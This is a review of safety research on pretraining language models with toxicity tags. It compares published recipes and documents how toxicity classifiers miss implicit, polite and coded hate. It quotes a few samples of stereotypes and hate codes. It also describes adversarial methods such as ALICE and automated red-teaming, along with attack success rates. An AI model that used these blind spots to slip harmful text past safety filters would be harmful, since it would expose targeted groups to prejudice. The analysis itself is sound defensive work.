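# Implicit and Adversarial Toxicity in Language Models Pretrained with Toxicity Tags

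## Toxicity tags, implicit toxicity and the question of the test

A toxicity tag is a short marker that developers add to a language model's training text to record whether an automatic classifier judged that text toxic. A model trained on tagged text should write less toxic text when someone puts the non-toxic tag in front of a prompt. How much harm this removes depends on what the classifier can recognise. A polite remark that some people "have been bred to be good at sports and entertainment, but not much else" can be harder to recognise as toxic than a sentence that swears at a group such as immigrants or Muslims and tells them to shut up once and for all.

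Perspective, a classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit, flagged all 140 hateful sentences with profanity that Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) gave it in *HateCheck*. The polite sentence comes from *ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022), which lists it among toxic statements that Perspective and other classifiers rated as neutral. A developer who used Perspective to tag training text would tag the swearing as toxic and could well tag the stereotype as clean. It is an open question whether a model trained with such tags still produces politely worded harmful text, and whether a hostile prompt can still make it produce harmful text of any kind.

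### Pretraining, classifiers and tags

Language models acquire most of what they know in pretraining, the first stage of training, when they learn from billions of words of web pages, books and code to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. The result is a base model, which continues text but has not yet been tuned to follow instructions or refuse requests. It imitates its sources, including the abusive ones. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) sampled text from five such models without a prompt, and every model produced text scoring over 0.5 for toxicity within 100 samples.

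Those scores come from a toxicity classifier, a separate model that gives a text a number between 0 and 1, which developers read as the probability that the text is toxic. The classifier learns what counts as toxic from human ratings. According to the model card of Unitary's *unbiased-toxic-roberta*, part of a software library called Detoxify, up to ten annotators rated each training comment. "Toxic" meant rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and somewhat likely to make a reader leave the discussion. This definition depends partly on how a comment affects a conversation, and a stereotype voiced politely among people who share it may drive nobody away. That may partly explain the classifier's trouble with such text.

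A threshold turns the number into a tag. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, scored single sentences with Detoxify and set the threshold at 0.00056, a value that makes sense only as a probability of toxicity. This threshold is so strict that a harmless complaint about being tired of writing an essay, which scored 0.0005 in Unitary's *How well can we detoxify comments online?*, would fall just below it. Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023), in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, used Perspective scores for chunks of 2,000 tokens. They reserved the toxic tag for chunks at 0.5 or above and the clean tag for chunks below 0.1, with no tag in between. A text with a score of 0.04 would get the toxic tag under the stricter rule and qualify for the clean tag under the looser one. So whether a tagger (the classifier that assigns the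 tags) misses a stereotype depends partly on the threshold the developer chooses. A lower threshold raises recall, the share of harmful texts that the classifier flags, and so reduces the miss rate, the share it lets through. It also produces more false positives, harmless texts tagged as toxic.

Conditional training is ordinary next-token training on the tagged text, so that the model learns what text follows each tag. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, give a compact account of what the extra signal does. Applied to toxicity, it runs as follows. Let $w$ be a candidate for the next token, $c$ the text so far, and $q$ the probability, judged from $c$ alone, that the text is of the toxic kind. A model without tags in effect blends two predictions:

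$$P(w \mid c) = q\,P(w \mid c, \text{toxic}) + (1-q)\,P(w \mid c, \text{clean}).$$

The weight $q$ is the model's estimate of the probability that the text is toxic, and whoever writes the prompt controls that estimate. A few abusive lines push $q$ towards 1 and make a toxic continuation more likely. A tag states the kind of text directly, so the prediction no longer has to depend on the estimate. Castillo and colleagues have since moved from a pair of tags to a vocabulary of 844 semantic features, but the reasoning is the same. With toxicity tags, though, "toxic" and "clean" are labels assigned by the tagger, and nothing in the formula ties those labels to actual harm.

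Tagging keeps toxic text in the training data and tries to prevent the model from imitating it during use. Deleting the text looks simpler, but Korbak and colleagues object that filtering reduces a model's capabilities, that good text is already scarce, and that a less varied training set can weaken robustness and amplify social biases. Prabhumoye and colleagues add that filtering can make a model worse at detecting bias and toxicity.

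The evidence for preferring tags is decent, but less one-sided than the argument for them. Prabhumoye and colleagues found that filtering cut the probability of a toxic continuation by 17%, while tags worded as instructions cut it by about 61% when the clean tag was placed before the prompt. Korbak and colleagues found that filtering competed well with tags. It caused a large drop in their main measure of general capability when the target was personal data or code style, but not when it was toxicity. In the toxicity experiments, however, it did lower accuracy on a word-prediction benchmark.

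### Polite harm, coded harm and provoked harm

Explicit toxicity is harmful text marked by slurs, profanity, insults or open threats. Implicit toxicity conveys harm without such words, through stereotype, insinuation, irony or context. Hartvigsen and colleagues point out that it can even be positive in sentiment. Praise for a group's athletic talent is one example. People still recognise implicit toxicity as harmful. In the human check of ToxiGen, annotators labelled 94.5% of the toxic examples as hate speech. But all three annotators agreed on how toxic a statement was in only 55% of cases, while at least two agreed in 93%.

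Coded language is implicit toxicity in words whose hostile meaning only some readers know. For example, neo-Nazis use the number 88 for "Heil Hitler" because H is the eighth letter of the alphabet. Coded language needs separate treatment because classifiers fail on it for a different reason. They have to infer the hostility of the remark about breeding from ordinary words, but they can catch 88 only if they were trained on examples of the code. In Scientific American's *How AI Is Learning to Identify Toxic Online Content*, Detoxify's makers concede that their models are likely to fail on unfamiliar examples of toxic language, and people invent codes so that they will be unfamiliar.

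Harm elicited by an adversarial prompt is defined by the input, so the output could be a slur, a stereotype or instructions for a crime. An adversarial prompt is one that somebody chose or searched for because it makes a model produce harmful text, and red-teaming is testing a model by deliberately trying to elicit such text. The usual summary figure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests or prompts that the model completes or complies with. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) reports a rate of 11% for a base model whose pretraining combined harmfulness tags with other measures, compared with 44% after standard pretraining. That is a large drop, but it was measured on prompts that are themselves unsafe, so it does not show how often the same model would produce a stereotype in reply to a harmless question.

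A model can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. Korbak and colleagues' conditionally trained model had an average toxicity score of 0.0011 when prompted with only the clean tag, compared with 0.0141 for standard pretraining. The average rose to 0.16 when the model was given the opening words of an insult about stupidity, a prompt found by automated red-teaming. The standard model reached 0.96 on its own worst prompts. The worst prompts they print for the conditionally trained model are openly abusive, so even this adversarial result is mostly about explicit toxicity.

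A detector's skill at implicit text does not reliably carry over to new text either. In *GPT-HateCheck* (2024), a detector fine-tuned on ToxiGen's implicit statements still did poorly on a fresh set of machine-written test cases. The closest comparison for generators is weaker evidence, because it involves no tags. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar, 2026) tested a method that steers a small model, GPT-2, during generation. The share of safe outputs fell from 100% on ordinary web prompts to 98.5% on ToxiGen prompts. However, the outputs were scored by Perspective, a classifier that ToxiGen's statements can fool, so the true drop may well be larger.

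### What "lexical" means

The toxicity taggers in the main experiments are neural networks, not lists of bad words. The Detoxify model that Korbak and colleagues used has 124 million parameters, the same number as the language models they trained with its help. Newer candidates are neural too. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) compares safety classifiers for labelling training text, the largest of which is a language model with 8 billion parameters. These classifiers still make mistakes, sometimes by flagging safe text as unsafe. In one benchmark, a smaller BERT-type classifier correctly labelled 91.7% of the unsafe items but only 25.0% of the safe ones.

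A word list would also make different mistakes from Perspective. In tests by Röttger and colleagues, Perspective caught 85.0% of the sentences that derogated a group implicitly, almost all of which a list should miss, but only 66.0% of those whose hostility lay in a slur, which a list should detect well.

Critics call these classifiers "lexical", which is defensible if it means that the networks rely on surface cues. In Unitary's example, inserting "stupid" before "essay" in that harmless complaint raises the score from 0.05% to 99.70%. Quotation also causes errors. Röttger and colleagues found that Perspective correctly passed only 15.6% of sentences that quote hate to denounce it. Over the whole test suite, it correctly classified 90% of the hateful cases and 48% of the harmless ones, according to *Learning from the Worst* (2020).

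The other strong cue is the mention of a minority. Hartvigsen and colleagues trace this to training data, citing one dataset in which more than 93% of the mentions of Jewish people are toxic, so a network can learn to associate the mention with toxicity regardless of what the text means. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) still warns of bias against text with identity terms and uses classifier scores for comparison, not as ground truth.

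This second cue can lead a classifier to flag polite stereotypes by accident. The example sentences for implicit derogation in *HateCheck* name the group they attack. Perspective also wrongly flagged 46% of *positive* statements about the same groups, so some of its 85.0% on implicit derogation may be due more to the group names than to the insults. The sentence about breeding lacks this cue because it refers to its target only as "they".

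Taggers can also give the same text very different scores. Unitary reports that Detoxify gives the claim that women are less smart than men a score of 91.41%. An undated article in the AI Incident Database reports that Perspective rated the same claim at 4%, and a two-word profane dismissal at 100%. Perspective may have changed since then. Even so, the contrast rules out the general claim that classifiers miss implicit toxicity, because what goes undetected depends on the tagger and the threshold.

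### Two expectations

One expectation is that the model copies the tagger's blind spots. A model learns to use the tag only as far as it helps to predict the text. Castillo and colleagues express this as the information that the signal carries about the coming text beyond what the context already reveals. A toxicity tag carries the tagger's verdict. If the tagger regularly marks polite stereotypes as clean, the model learns to associate the clean tag with them, among other things, and a request for clean text removes the swearing but leaves the prejudice.

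Alternatively, the model may learn a broader idea of toxicity than the tagger had. Prabhumoye and colleagues hope for something like this when they write that toxicity information can guide the model "to detect toxic content and hence generate non-toxic text". How this would happen is conjecture, but a language model sees far more text than a classifier trained on rated comments, and slurs and politely worded stereotypes often come from the same authors in the same documents. The model might therefore associate the toxic tag with hostile writers, and the clean tag would then steer it away from everything such writers produce. Tagging long chunks could help, because a polite stereotype inside an abusive chunk also gets the toxic tag.

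In an example from Prabhumoye and colleagues, the untagged model continues a sentence about African Americans with the claim that they are all lazy, while the tagged model, given a clean tag, writes about equal treatment in voting. This looks encouraging, but it is a single example, and the untagged continuation is a blunt generalisation about a named group, which Perspective may well flag, so both expectations predict an improvement here. The tagged models also gained 1.3% on four bias-detection tests. This is modest support for the broader idea, and it concerns classifying other people's text.

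One could also examine the model's internal states. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) describes a probe, a simple classifier trained on those states using 500 safe and 500 unsafe examples, that measures how well the model separates the two. Such a probe would bear on this dispute only if someone ran it on text that the tagger mislabeled.

The expectations differ only on text that the tagger misses, so the choice of scorer is decisive. The scorer is the classifier, language model or person that judges the trained model's outputs. Korbak and colleagues scored outputs with Detoxify, which had also assigned the tags, and Prabhumoye and colleagues used Perspective for both tasks. When the tagger is also the scorer, a model that inherited all its blind spots and a model that overcame them can receive the same score, because the scorer misses the harmful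 text on which they differ. Prabhumoye and colleagues defend their choice by citing an earlier finding that Perspective scores correlate at 0.97 with human ratings, but this resolves the problem only if the people in that comparison rated a fair amount of implicit toxicity.

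## How tags are added to pretraining text and used to steer generation

Tagging pretraining text requires choosing a tagger, a threshold, how much text each tag covers, and how to use the tags when the trained model generates text. Published recipes differ on all four, and some of these choices matter a good deal for text that is hard to classify.

The basic method predates its use in pretraining for safety. Castillo and colleagues describe how CTRL, a language model from 2019, learned from control codes that recorded a text's source, such as its web address or its section of Reddit. A year later, *RealToxicityPrompts* tested control tokens as a way to reduce toxicity, an approach it called attribute conditioning, and Korbak and colleagues cite it as an early success. In 2023, two groups used toxicity tags throughout pretraining. Their models are small by today's standards, but more recent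 training recipes build on their work.

### A tag before every sentence

Korbak and colleagues took 1.95 million documents, or 3.32 billion tokens, from a public text collection called the Pile. They used Detoxify to score the toxicity of each sentence separately, because it was trained mostly on short comments. They put a "bad" token before each sentence that scored above a strict threshold and a "good" token before every other sentence. They found that tagging each sentence worked substantially better than putting one tag on a whole document.

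Suppose a document consists of sentences $x^1, \dots, x^n$ with tags $c^1, \dots, c^n$. Conditional training maximises the log-probability of the whole sequence, tags included:

$$\log \pi_\theta(c^1, x^1, \dots, c^n, x^n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big[ \log \pi_\theta(c^i \mid \text{past}_i) + \log \pi_\theta(x^i \mid \text{past}_i, c^i) \Big].$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model assigns, and $\text{past}_i$ is everything before sentence $i$, including the earlier tags. The term for $x^i$ trains the model to predict what kind of sentence follows each tag. The term for $c^i$ trains it to predict the tag, which means guessing from the text so far whether Detoxify will flag the next sentence. Korbak and colleagues don't use this second ability, but a later recipe depends on it.

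A random 1% of sentences had no tag. The team's main measure of capability compares a model's predictions with text from GPT-3, which contains no tags. They suspect that a model trained only on tagged sentences does worse on this measure because untagged text is unfamiliar. Leaving out a few tags improved results slightly, with almost no increase in toxicity.

To generate text, the team prompts the model with a start-of-document marker followed by the clean tag. They then set the probability of both tags to zero so the model cannot write either one. Otherwise, the model could put the toxic tag before its next sentence and condition the text that follows on it.

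But the block creates a mismatch between training, where nearly every sentence had its own tag, and generation, where only the first sentence has one. From the second sentence on, the model has to rely on its own estimate of how likely the text is to be toxic, which the tag was supposed to replace. A clean opening sentence should keep that estimate low, at least in a short sample. In a parallel experiment on Python code, the team instead let the model write the clean tag before each new line and deleted the tags afterwards.

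Mean toxicity was about thirteen times lower for the tagged model than for the standard one (0.0011 versus 0.0141), based on 4,096 samples of up to 128 tokens from each. Toxicity fell by a similar order of magnitude among the most toxic samples. The score was still falling at the end of training. There was little sign that tagging harmed the model in other ways. The tagged model slightly beat the standard one at predicting the last word of a passage and came close to it on a set of language-understanding tasks after fine-tuning, although its samples were somewhat less varied.

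The drop is impressive, but the new mean is still about twice the tagging threshold of 0.00056. A training sentence with that score would have been tagged toxic, though the typical sample may be less toxic than the mean suggests because a few high scores can raise an average. Detoxify also scored whole samples here, not single sentences, so the scores aren't directly comparable to the threshold. The team chose the threshold partly based on how toxic the resulting samples were, which may make the result look slightly better than it is. They tuned the competing methods in the same way, so this should affect the comparison between methods less.

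Nothing in this experiment tells us whether a model with far more than 124 million parameters would get more out of the same tags.

### Tags written as plain English

Prabhumoye and colleagues used a larger corpus, with 339 billion tokens from 15 datasets, and much longer stretches of text. They scored each 2,000-token sample separately because a score for a whole document can misrepresent its parts. One document in their appendix received a Perspective score of 0.085 as a whole, but an average of 0.205 when split into 2,000-character pieces. Under their rules, only the lower score would qualify for the clean tag.

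MEDA (meta-data augmentation) and INST (instruction augmentation) are two ways to tag pretraining text. MEDA puts a rounded toxicity score before a sample, "toxicity: 0.5" for toxic samples and "toxicity: 0.1" for clean ones. INST uses ordinary sentences, chosen at random from a few phrasings, such as "This is a non-toxic post. Post:" for clean samples and matching phrasings for toxic ones.

Not every eligible sample got its tag. Both methods tagged 90% of the toxic samples. For the clean ones, INST tagged 90% and MEDA 50%. The idea was that the model should also see plain text of both kinds and so generalise better. The shares work out as follows:

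| Perspective score | Share of all samples | Tagged by MEDA | Tagged by INST |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or above | 4.14% | 3.73% | 3.73% |
| 0.1 to below 0.5 | about 61% | none | none |
| Below 0.1 | 34.59% | 17.3% | 31.13% |

The last two columns are also shares of all samples. Most of the corpus falls in the middle band and gets no tag. Leaving uncertain cases untagged is sensible, and it matters for implicit toxicity. If Perspective gives a chunk full of polite stereotypes a score of 0.2, the model at least does not learn to associate that chunk with the clean tag, though it does not learn to associate it with the toxic tag either.

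For the main experiments, the team trained models with 357 million and 1.3 billion parameters, each on 96 million and on 150 million samples (roughly 190 and 300 billion tokens). Every model then generated 25 continuations of at most 20 tokens for each of the roughly 100,000 prompts in *RealToxicityPrompts*. The main measure, toxicity probability, is the chance that at least one of a prompt's 25 continuations is toxic according to Perspective.

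With the clean tag in front of the prompt, INST cut the probability of getting at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries by an average of 61% across the four models, and MEDA cut it by 54%. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on more data, INST lowered the probability from 0.37 to 0.14, so about one prompt in seven still led to a toxic continuation. In a larger model with 8.3 billion parameters, INST cut the probability by 69.5%, from 0.35 to 0.11, while filtering cut it by 19.6%.

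Almost all of this gain depends on putting the clean tag in the prompt. Without the tag, INST reduced toxicity probability by only 5% to 10% in the four main models, less than filtering did. So the tagged data mainly gave users a way to control toxicity and did little to make the model less toxic by default. If an operator forgets the clean tag, or an interface lets someone remove it, the model behaves much like an ordinary one. Prabhumoye and colleagues point out that the toxic tag can also be used to generate toxic text.

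The comparison of 61% for tags against 17% for filtering is also uneven, because the filter removed only the worst 4% of the data and kept the whole middle band, while the clean tag steers the model toward text like the cleanest third. A stricter filter, which replaced samples scoring above 0.35 with cleaner ones, came much closer to the tags. It cut toxicity probability by 36.8% in the smallest set-up, compared with 59.3% for INST. The team did not try an even stricter filter because they would have struggled to find enough clean text to replace what it removed.

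Coarse tags seem to work better than exact ones. Adding the raw Perspective score to the pretraining text, to two decimal places, reduced toxicity probability by just 7%. The reported reduction with rounded scores is much larger, though the paper gives it as 36% in the text and about 50% in a results table for what appears to be the same model. One plausible reason is that the same two rounded labels appear millions of times in training, while each exact score is comparatively rare.

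Steering may not require many tags. In one variant, INST put the clean tag on only 3.8% of samples, so about 7.5% of the data carried a tag once toxic tags were included. The 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on fewer samples still showed a 59.6% reduction in toxicity, close to the 62.7% it reached with the full number of tags. In the 357-million-parameter model trained on more samples, however, the reduction was 27.4% instead of 59.7%. Korbak and colleagues mention that Google's much larger PaLM 2 (2023) achieved good results on toxicity with control tokens on only a fraction of its pretraining data.

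Every continuation stopped at 20 tokens, so these figures show only that the clean tag affects the next sentence or so. The effect of a tag that covered 2,000 tokens in training could last much longer, but these continuations are too short to test that. They also leave little room for an insinuation that builds over a paragraph.

### A tag that the model learns to predict

*Safety Pretraining* differs in both tagging and generation. It marks harmful passages with a single token, "potentially unsafe content", and leaves safe text untagged.

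The tagger is more elaborate than Detoxify or Perspective. GPT-4o-mini first scored a sample of web text from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe) using a written rubric. Two cheaper models then scored the full corpus: Qwen 2.5-7B, given the same rubric, and a smaller classifier fine-tuned on scored examples. The team kept the higher of the two scores to miss as little unsafe text as possible, accepting more false positives.

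Two details of this tagger are relevant to implicit toxicity. The rubric lists "stereotypes, or prejudiced remarks without aggressive intent" under score 3, so the score depends on content as well as rudeness. The training mixture for the smaller classifiers also included 3,000 toxic statements from ToxiGen. But the rubric covers much more than toxicity. For example, financial advice from somebody without credentials can score 2. The tag therefore represents harm in a broad sense, and a model that learned to avoid it could be avoiding several different kinds of content.

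The team inserts tags at random positions in each unsafe passage, equal in number to 5% of its tokens, or about ten in a 200-token passage. They also tried 3% and 10%, but 5% gave the best safety results. The tags are used through the model's predictions, since tags scattered through a passage cannot serve as an instruction at the start of a prompt.

A rough calculation shows why. Suppose that the tag takes up 5% of positions in text that the tagger judged unsafe and never appears anywhere else. Let $y$ be the text so far and $q(y)$ the probability, judged from $y$, that it belongs to the unsafe kind. A perfect predictor would then give the tag a probability of

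$$P(\text{tag} \mid y) \approx 0.05\, q(y).$$

The model's probability for the tag is thus a small built-in harm detector that anyone running the model can read at every step. Korbak and colleagues try to make the model's estimate of toxicity irrelevant by stating in advance whether the text is toxic. *Safety Pretraining* instead uses that estimate to choose between continuations.

It does so with an algorithm called SafeBeam. Ordinary beam search keeps several partial texts, called beams, extends each of them by several possible tokens, and keeps the most probable results. SafeBeam adds a check for the tag. With $k$ beams, each step runs as follows:

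1. Extend every beam by each of its $N$ most probable next tokens, which gives $k \times N$ candidates.
2. For each candidate, add up the log-probability of the text and look one token ahead to find the probability that the tag would come next.
3. Discard the half of the candidates with the highest tag probability.
4. From the remaining half, keep the $k$ candidates with the highest log-probability as the new beams.

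With 4 beams and 10 possible next tokens for each, for example, the algorithm would compare 40 candidates, drop the 20 that look most dangerous, and continue with the 4 most probable of the remaining 20. When the text is finished, it returns the most probable surviving beam. The look-ahead requires extra computation for every candidate.

SafeBeam ranks candidates only against each other and always discards half, so it loses harmless candidates when all are harmless and can't reject every candidate when all are harmful. A follow-up to the recipe, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, describes a fallback for the harmful case. If the model produces the tag itself, generation stops, and whoever serves the model can substitute a standard refusal.

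A relative rule has an advantage over a fixed limit on tag probability. In training, unsafe passages of any substantial length contained tags, so the absence of tags is evidence that a text is safe. After 100 tokens without a tag, a perfect predictor's odds that the text is unsafe would fall about 170-fold ($0.95^{100} \approx 0.006$). Real models are unlikely to match this calculation closely, but to the extent that they do, the tag probability would shrink as an untagged text grew longer, and a fixed limit would gradually stop working. SafeBeam compares candidates of equal length, so this effect largely cancels out.

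SafeBeam can steer away from a stereotype only if the model has learned to predict the tag after it, so SafeBeam is still limited by the tagger's failures to detect toxicity.

The models had 1.7 billion parameters and followed the architecture and training set-up of SmolLM2, an open model trained on educational web pages, mathematics, code and synthetic text. The safety results are attack success rates, so there is no figure for ordinary generation to compare with the other recipes. Measured after fine-tuning on harmless maths problems, the attack success rate fell from 38.8% to 8.4%. This drop can't be attributed to the tag alone, because the training data also included harmful web pages rewritten as educational text, refusals and moral lessons, and these alone lowered the rate to 20.0%.

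### When tagging should begin

All three recipes add tags during pretraining, which takes a lot of compute because the tagger has to run on the whole corpus. Two of the teams tried adding tags later and found it less effective. Korbak and colleagues took standard models that had completed half or 90% of their training and switched them to conditional training for the rest. Both ended up clearly more toxic than the model trained with tags from the start. In *Safety Pretraining*, the attack success rate after the same maths fine-tuning was about 30% when the harmfulness tag was added only during instruction tuning, compared with about 8% when it was added during pretraining.

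*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) examines the question in more detail, with the same tag, the same model size and 600 billion tokens. Its models were trained on safe text alone for the first 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining, before the tags and rewritten data were introduced together. SafeBeam worked best when the tags were present from the start, plausibly because it reads the tag and so benefits when the model has had more training on it. With ordinary sampling, which ignores the tag, the base model was safest when the tags were introduced at 20% or 60%. But introducing tags earlier also means more tagged text in total, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of timing from the effect of quantity.

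### Control signals outside the text

More recent work has moved away from using a pair of labels. MeCo, a 2025 method, trains models on metadata about each document, and Castillo and colleagues note that it can reduce harmful output and make training more efficient. Their own method keeps the control signal out of the text.

Castillo and colleagues use a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable topic or style. They run Gemma 3 4B, an existing model, over segments of 128 tokens and record which features are active anywhere in each segment. After removing unclear features and merging similar ones, they have 844 units. For each segment, the new model receives some of the active units as positive signals and some of the inactive ones as negative signals. A separate encoder processes these signals, and the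 part of the model that generates text can read the result but cannot change it.

During generation, the model predicts which units should be active in the next segment and writes the segment to match, unless a user supplies other units. This method avoids the mismatch in the sentence-tag recipe, where the signal disappears after the first sentence. It also lets a developer train the model without first deciding which kinds of text to control.

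The information that such a signal adds to the context also has a formula. If $C$ is the context, $F$ the signal and $Y$ the text that follows, Castillo and colleagues write it as

$$I(Y; F \mid C) = H(Y \mid C) - H(Y \mid C, F),$$

where $H$ is the remaining uncertainty about the text. If the context already gives everything away, the difference is zero and the model has no reason to learn the signal. The team therefore splices training segments together so that the earlier text is a poorer guide to what follows. The formula applies to toxicity tags as well. After a page of abuse, the toxic tag on the next sentence adds little, while a tag at the very start of a sample, where INST places it, has no context to compete with.

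In tests of steering in general, rather than toxicity specifically, their 3-billion-parameter model steers more strongly than Pythia-2.8B, an open model of similar size, without losing fluency. Replacing the toxicity classifier with Gemma's features does not remove the tagger's blind spots either, because a user can steer away from polite prejudice only if some combination of the 844 units picks it out. Finding that combination is not trivial. When the team translated one-sentence descriptions of new concepts into units, the resulting settings had an average similarity of 0.41 to those obtained from labelled examples, where 1 is a perfect match.

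### The recipes side by side

The table uses INST for the work of Prabhumoye and colleagues, since it was the stronger of their two methods.

| | Korbak and colleagues | Prabhumoye and colleagues | *Safety Pretraining* | Castillo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagger | Detoxify | Perspective | Higher score of Qwen 2.5-7B and a smaller classifier | Features of Gemma 3 4B |
| Unit of text | One sentence | 2,000 tokens | Passage judged unsafe | 128 tokens |
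| Rule | Toxic tag above 0.00056, otherwise clean tag | Toxic tag from 0.5, clean tag below 0.1, no tag between | Unsafe on a rubric from 0 to 5 | Feature active anywhere in the segment |
| Form of the tag | Token before the sentence | English phrase before the sample | Token at 5% of positions, in unsafe text only | Positive and negative units in a separate encoder |
| Generation | Start from the clean tag and block both tags | Put the clean tag before the prompt | SafeBeam drops the half of the candidates most likely to produce the tag | Model predicts the units, or a user sets them |
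| Parameters | 124 million | 357 million to 8.3 billion | 1.7 billion | 3 billion |
| Main result | Mean toxicity from 0.0141 to 0.0011 | Toxicity probability down 61% on average in the four main models | Attack success rate from 38.8% to 8.4%, together with rewritten data | Stronger steering than Pythia-2.8B |

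## Which harmful text the taggers miss

Every recipe that uses toxicity tags relies on the tagger's labels, so it matters how often those labels are wrong and on what kind of text. To measure how much harmful text a tagger misses, researchers need texts that have been labeled independently of it. Several datasets provide these for implicit toxicity, though researchers have tested some taggers on them far more thoroughly than others.

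### Datasets of implicit hate

Many collections of abusive text are a poor test of taggers because researchers gather them with keyword searches of social media, which are quick but mostly find posts that contain the keywords. Hartvigsen and colleagues found that only 30% of posts in a 2017 Twitter collection that relied on offensive keywords were free of profanity.

Three datasets of human-written text contain much more implicit material. The Implicit Hate Corpus (2021) consists of posts from hate groups on Twitter. Social Bias Frames (2020) draws on social media more widely, and its annotators answered detailed questions about each post. Hartvigsen and colleagues followed this approach when they asked people which group a ToxiGen sentence targets and how. For DynaHate, the dataset from *Learning from the Worst*, people tried to write texts that a classifier would get wrong. ToxiGen is far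 larger than any of these three datasets, and a language model generated its text.

| Dataset | Source | Texts | Hateful | All texts without listed profanity | Hateful texts without listed profanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit Hate Corpus | Twitter | 22,584 | 39.6% | 96.8% | at least 92% |
| Social Bias Frames | Social media | 44,671 | 44.8% | 71.5% | at least 36% |
| DynaHate | People trying to fool a classifier | 41,134 | 53.9% | 83.3% | at least 69% |
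| ToxiGen | GPT-3 | 274,186 | about 50% | 98.2% | about 97% |

Hartvigsen and colleagues call a text implicit if it contains no word from a list of profanities. Their count includes harmless texts, so it doesn't directly give the share of hateful texts that are implicit. For the three human-written datasets, the last column gives the lowest possible share, calculated by assuming that every text with a listed word is hateful. For ToxiGen, it gives the average of the shares they report for toxic sentences about each group.

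The difference matters most for Social Bias Frames, because up to 64% of its hateful posts could contain profanity. A classifier might do fairly well on it just by spotting swear words. The Implicit Hate Corpus is a much cleaner test of whether a classifier can detect implicit hate.

None of these figures measures coded language separately. Coded terms missing from the word list count as implicit, along with stereotypes and sarcasm. Human labels can also miss coded language. In one ToxiGen sentence, the writer thanks "MGTOW" and doubts they would have made it without finding the group. Annotators rated the sentence harmless, and Hartvigsen and colleagues suspect that they didn't recognise MGTOW as a misogynistic group. A test based on these labels would count a tagger that passes the sentence as correct, so measured miss rates probably understate how much coded language gets through.

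### ToxiGen

Hartvigsen and colleagues built ToxiGen partly because classifiers tend to treat the mention of a minority as a sign of toxicity. They prompted GPT-3 with a few example sentences about a group, either all toxic or all harmless, and had it write another like them. This produced 136,781 sentences from toxic prompts and 137,405 from harmless ones, covering 13 groups: Black, Asian, Native American, Latino, Jewish, Muslim, Chinese, Mexican and Middle Eastern people, LGBTQ+ people, women, and people with mental or physical disabilities. Each group has more than 10,000 sentences of each kind. This balance is the dataset's main advantage, since a classifier that flags every mention of Muslims would get about half of the sentences about Muslims wrong.

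The sentences average about 90 characters. A miss on one of them is therefore more informative about Korbak and colleagues' recipe, which tagged single sentences, than about Prabhumoye and colleagues' recipe, which tagged chunks of 2,000 tokens. The text surrounding a sentence in such a chunk could raise or lower the score.

Three people rated the harm of each of 792 ToxiGen test sentences from 1 to 5, and a score above 3 counted as toxic. For about 90% of the machine-written sentences, a majority of raters thought a human had written them. Harm ratings also did not differ significantly between raters imagining a person as the author and raters imagining an AI system. These results make ToxiGen a reasonable stand-in for text that people write. However, only about 10% of the raters identified as Black and 6% as LGBTQ+, so members of several targeted groups had little influence on the labels.

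The labels in the full dataset are less reliable than those in the checked test set. A sentence counts as toxic if it came from a toxic prompt, regardless of what GPT-3 wrote. When people rated a further 8,960 sentences, they judged only 58% of the ordinary sentences from toxic prompts to be toxic, while they agreed with the label for 90% of sentences from harmless prompts. A classifier that marks a "toxic" sentence from the full dataset as harmless may therefore be correct. People also labelled 94.5% of toxic examples as hate speech, but that figure doesn't contradict the 58% because it covers only sentences they had already rated as toxic.

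A small part of ToxiGen, 14,174 sentences, was designed to be harder to classify. As GPT-3 generated these sentences, an algorithm called ALICE used scores from HateBERT, a classifier of abusive language, to steer the wording toward text that HateBERT would misclassify. Among sentences that people rated as toxic, HateBERT missed 59% of those made with ALICE and 27% of the others. It also wrongly flagged 16% of the harmless sentences made with ALICE and 11% of the other harmless ones.

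The 59% figure is a miss rate for HateBERT, not for toxicity classifiers in general. The algorithm searched for HateBERT's particular weaknesses, and a classifier with different training data may rely on different cues. Hartvigsen and colleagues also tested a second classifier, ToxDectRoBERTa, and the adversarial sentences affected it less. They measured AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen toxic text a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. HateBERT's AUC fell from 0.72 on ordinary ToxiGen sentences to 0.44 on the adversarial ones, below the 0.5 expected from guessing. ToxDectRoBERTa's fell from 0.65 to 0.59.

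### Miss rates of the taggers

Among the taggers in the main experiments, the evidence on implicit hate is clearest for Perspective. *Unveiling the Implicit Toxicity in Large Language Models* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2023) measured how often Perspective and four other classifiers labelled toxic text from existing datasets as non-toxic. The explicit tweets in the first results column come from the 2017 keyword collection.

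| Classifier | Explicit tweets missed | ToxiGen missed | Implicit Hate Corpus missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 14.1% | 72.3% | 72.9% |
| OpenAI's Moderation | 73.2% | 67.9% | 74.6% |
| RoBERTa fine-tuned on ToxiGen | 14.4% | 34.0% | 42.1% |
| RoBERTa fine-tuned on chatbot conversations | 1.9% | 20.9% | 16.1% |
| Davinci003, a language model with a prompt | 6.2% | 9.2% | 11.4% |

Perspective missed nearly three quarters of the implicit material but only one seventh of the explicit tweets, which is strong evidence that it often fails to detect politely worded hate. Wen and colleagues describe the classifiers' performance on these older datasets as impressive. That is fair for the bottom two rows but hard to reconcile with the first.

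The result also looks very different from Röttger and colleagues' finding that Perspective caught 85.0% of sentences that derogated a group implicitly. Perspective may have changed between 2020 and 2023, and the test material differs. The implicit examples in *HateCheck* are short and name their target, while tweets from hate groups are probably messier and depend more on what their readers already believe. A web corpus contains both kinds of text, so a developer who uses Perspective shouldn't rely on the 85.0% figure.

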